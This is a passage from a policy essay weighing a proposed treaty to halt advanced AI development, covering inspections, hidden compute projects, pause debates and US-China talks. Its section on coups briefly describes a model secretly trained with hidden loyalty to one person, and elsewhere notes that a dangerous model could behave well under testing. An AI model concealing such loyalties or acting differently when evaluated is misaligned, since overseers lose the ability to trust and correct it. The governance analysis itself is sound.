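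The vetoes create a serious weakness, because any member may request a challenge inspection of a suspect site but the Council must approve it unanimously. China and the United States could therefore each block searches on their own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the accused state no such power. Their draft is stricter about access, letting inspectors into a site within 24 hours instead of about five days.

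The draft relies heavily on spies and informers to make up for this. The United States and China would each run its own verification effort with access to everything the staff collected, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. This is realistic because defectors, exiles or foreign intelligence services helped expose four of the five states caught cheating on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a tip about a secret American or Chinese project would lead to an inspection only if the accused government agreed.

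Members would start with sanctions against violators and could go as far as sabotage, seizing chips or bombing data centres. They could also target a state that never joined. Yudkowsky called in 2023 for governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The draft treaty allows force only as a last resort. The attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat is gone, and it may not annex territory or overthrow a government.

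However, a member could attack on what it considers "credible evidence", without waiting for inspectors to confirm it. In 2003 the American and British governments considered their evidence of Iraqi weapons programmes credible, but it was wrong. The Council would review an attack afterwards, and the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. These provisions would legalise, at least for those two countries, the selective enforcement seen in the nuclear cases.

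Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a state could leave with a year's notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would first have to give up or disable its large computing clusters and chip-making machines, and could still be attacked after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the nuclear treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centres.

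### Clubs, limits and monopolies

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) compares verified limits on development, such as a halt, with two other ways to divide control.

| Design | Who may build the most capable AI | What inspectors watch | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation with rules of use | A few great powers | Chips and know-how going to other countries | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
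| Verified limits | Nobody, above an agreed limit | What every large cluster is computing | Disputed |
| International monopoly | One joint body | Whether anyone else has a large cluster | Acheson-Lilienthal plan, never adopted |

Under the first design, the great powers would keep advanced AI to themselves, agree on how to use it and share some of the benefits, for instance by letting other countries use models they cannot copy. This design is the easiest to negotiate because it protects the lead of the states that would have to enforce it. It works well if the danger levels off as models improve. A nuclear power that can already strike back gains little from one more warhead, which made it easier for Washington and Moscow to limit their arsenals. But if every better model brings a further advantage, the great powers will keep racing.

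Verified limits on AI would also restrain the great powers, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which great powers had accepted such limits on developing an important military technology that had no substitute. The great powers gave up germ weapons when they had nuclear ones, and the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences once such defences began to look workable. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the main naval powers scrapped dozens of their largest warships. The treaty is a better precedent than most, because battleships were then the measure of naval power. But it limited the number and size of ships, which spies could observe in harbour, and it lapsed at the end of 1936 after Japan withdrew.

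A monopoly would apply the logic of the 1946 plan to chips, since any very large cluster outside the joint body would break the rules. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a cap holds many competitors at the same level, just short of the next advance, where each could gain a great deal by cheating. They think a monopoly might avoid this danger. The danger applies directly to the MIRI draft. The researchers conclude that it is too early to tell which design is most feasible.

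### What a hidden project could do

The objection that bans drive work underground is stronger for AI than for uranium enrichment. A trained model is a file, so a thief can copy it without building anything, and researchers can carry better training methods in their heads. A halt would also increase the reward for cheating. A developer with a few thousand hidden chips would be far behind in an open race, but might take the lead if everyone else had stopped.

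The smuggling estimates give a sense of scale. Suppose a government hides 1% of the roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks had reached China by the end of 2025. One H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the precision the draft uses as its standard. If the project achieves 40% of that, its speed is

6,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

That comes to about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in a month and 8 × 10²⁵ in a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

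| Amount of training | Operations | Time the hidden project needs |
|---|---|---|
| Draft's threshold for monitoring | 10²² | about 1 hour |
| Draft's limit on retraining older models | 10²³ | about 11 hours |
| Draft's limit on new models | 10²⁴ | 4 to 5 days |
| Kaplan's upper bound for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | about 15 months |

Under the draft's own assumptions of lower precision and 50% use, the work would go two and a half times as fast. At $500,000 for every 16, the chips would cost a little over $200 million before any smuggler's markup, a sum many governments could afford.

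Such a project might well escape notice. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A site with 6,600 H100-equivalents would use about 9 megawatts of electricity, no more than many factories use. A cluster of only 80 would exceed the draft's main limit within a year.

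The calculation leaves out much of what makes AI development hard. Developers run many experiments before a final training run, and these experiments can use more computing power than the run itself. A hidden team could not recruit openly or learn from millions of users, and any member might defect. Secrecy slowed Iraq's bomb programme for similar reasons. But a team that started from a published or stolen model would need far less computing power, staff and user feedback.

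The hidden chips would be 0.03% of the roughly 22 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. If all other development stopped, then under the simple formula the ban would backfire only if the hidden work were more than 3,000 times as dangerous per chip. But if one superintelligence is enough for disaster, a single capable state is the case in which Reynolds was right. The ban would then only delay the disaster, and the length of the delay would depend on how quickly the hidden project could improve its methods.

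### A fixed limit with improving methods

The same number of training operations produces a better model every year. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the fall at about sixfold. If progress continued at the newer rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations a year from now would be as good as one trained with 6 × 10²⁴ today, and a model trained with 10²⁴ operations two years from now would be as good as one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ today. To hold ability constant, the treaty would have to cut its limit sixfold every year. After three years the limit on new models would be below 5 × 10²¹, half the level at which monitoring now starts.

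The table shows how long it would take to match a training run of 10²⁶ operations using today's methods. The last column assumes 16 H100-equivalents, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, running for a year at 40% use.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | A run at the limit of 10²⁴ | A year on an unmonitored cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
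| 1.5 times | 11 years | 15 years |

The first two rates come from years in which thousands of researchers worked openly with a growing number of chips. A research ban would presumably slow progress, but nobody knows by how much. The last row only illustrates what a slowdown would achieve. The restrictions on research are the least tested part of the draft but matter most, because if they failed, the chip register would stop protecting anyone within a few years.

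Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how people used finished models. That judgement is now outdated, because AI does a growing share of research at the leading laboratories. A treaty signed today would have to restrict some uses of existing models, which Scher and colleagues said would require more invasive measures.

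### Would a lasting pause need a police state?

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounts a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause was possible or would help. The fear that a pause would require tyranny became prominent in this debate. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause in only some countries would push research into illegal laboratories and to places with looser rules. Belrose also argued that a worldwide pause would need a form of global government that unacceptably raised the risk of "permanent global tyranny". Matthew Barnett, another participant, argued that an indefinite pause would require something like a worldwide police state.

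Belrose made two further objections. The first was that safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on new models, so a pause would leave them to speculate. The second was that if chips kept improving during a pause, ending it would release years of progress at once. Chip performance per dollar has historically doubled every two and a half years, and at that rate the same budget would buy 16 times as much computing power after a decade. The MIRI draft addresses the second objection by restricting chip design and allowing limits on chip production, but it has no equally good answer to the first.

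Jeffrey Heninger, then a researcher at AI Impacts, replied to Barnett that ordinary regulation has stalled technologies in free countries. For example, American regulators approved no construction of new nuclear power reactors between 1978 and 2012, and the country did not become a dictatorship. But reactors take years to build in plain view, and high costs and cheap gas also put investors off. France and China kept building reactors, so the technology stalled in one country, which is the kind of partial pause that Belrose expected to fail.

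Bans on creating gene-edited babies are harder to enforce, because the work needs only an ordinary laboratory. Many countries have such bans. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of edited twins, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Few others are known to have tried. The bans have held fairly well with little surveillance, but breaking them brings no military advantage and not much money. These cases refute the claim that stopping a technology always takes a police state, but they are poor evidence about a technology that governments want for their own defence.

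Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), answer that the ban would bind governments too. The draft treaty's text does bind them, and its monitoring covers military and intelligence data centres. However, foreign inspectors would have less physical access to the most sensitive ones, where a government would most likely hide a forbidden project.

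The number of people the authorities would have to watch depends on how small a dangerous project can be. At first, inspectors would mainly monitor large computing clusters and a few thousand specialists, far fewer people than the 8 billion in Bostrom's panopticon. If methods kept improving, home computers would eventually be enough for a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Barnett's argument is therefore weak when applied to a five-year pause and much stronger when applied to a fifty-year one, unless the research ban works very well.

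A pause could easily last longer than its supporters intended. If lifting the ban required companies to prove that a new model was safe, they might never manage it, because a dangerous model could behave well under testing. But most governments would probably abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule to preserve it, so the treaty is more likely to fail by gradually breaking down, as the naval limits did.

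### Coups and the danger of a single project

Advanced AI could itself make tyranny easier. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and some may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described how AI could replace those people. A head of state could staff the army and civil service with systems that obey only him. A developer could secretly train a model to serve one person while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a small group could have sole use of a model far better than any other at hacking and planning.

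Scher and colleagues argue that their treaty would lower the risk of authoritarian rule. Without it, they say, perhaps one to ten people would end up controlling the first superintelligence, a far greater risk than inspectors pose. This is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, the treaty would restrict liberty long before it could prevent a coup, and that coup may never have been possible.

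An international monopoly looks worse in this light because it would deliberately give one organisation sole use of the best models. In a 2024 essay, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that Western companies should not merge their efforts, largely because a single project would concentrate power. More governments would watch an international project, but it would also have no rival.

Researchers have proposed several checks:

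- **Models that refuse.** Developers would train models not to help anyone seize power illegally, and outside auditors would search for hidden loyalties. This protects against misuse by staff, but whoever controls the training can remove the refusals.
- **Shared keys.** Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a version of the rule that two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. Large training runs could start only if several governments approved. They point out that each government would have to examine the technology before trusting it, which could also teach it how to interfere.
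- **Divided access.** Courts, legislatures and opposing parties would have models as good as the executive's, so that no one office had an overwhelming advantage.
- **Votes that shift.** In 2025 Hadshar and William MacAskill suggested Intelsat, an organisation set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, as a model. Members' votes followed their investment, so the United States began with a majority and later lost it.

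Shared keys seem the most promising because they do not depend on the goodwill of the people running the project. But they also give every key-holder a veto, the issue that divided Baruch and Gromyko. The MIRI draft includes such a check for approving training runs but not for using force, which one government can do alone.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but they announced no limit on AI training. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology,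 according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and the Chinese version simply refers to AI.

Before the meeting, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to rule it out either. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that the world may have lost the power to halt AI's advance but can still write rules for its use. It also notes that Anthropic, one of the companies a halt would restrain, has argued that laboratories and governments may need to agree in advance on ways to slow or stop development until safeguards catch up.

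Scher and colleagues did not expect governments to accept their treaty soon. They outlined six stages, with secure communication channels in the second and binding limits in the fourth. The September agreement is an early step in that scheme. At sixfold gains a year, a treaty signed two years later would need a limit 36 times lower to hold AI to the same level of ability.
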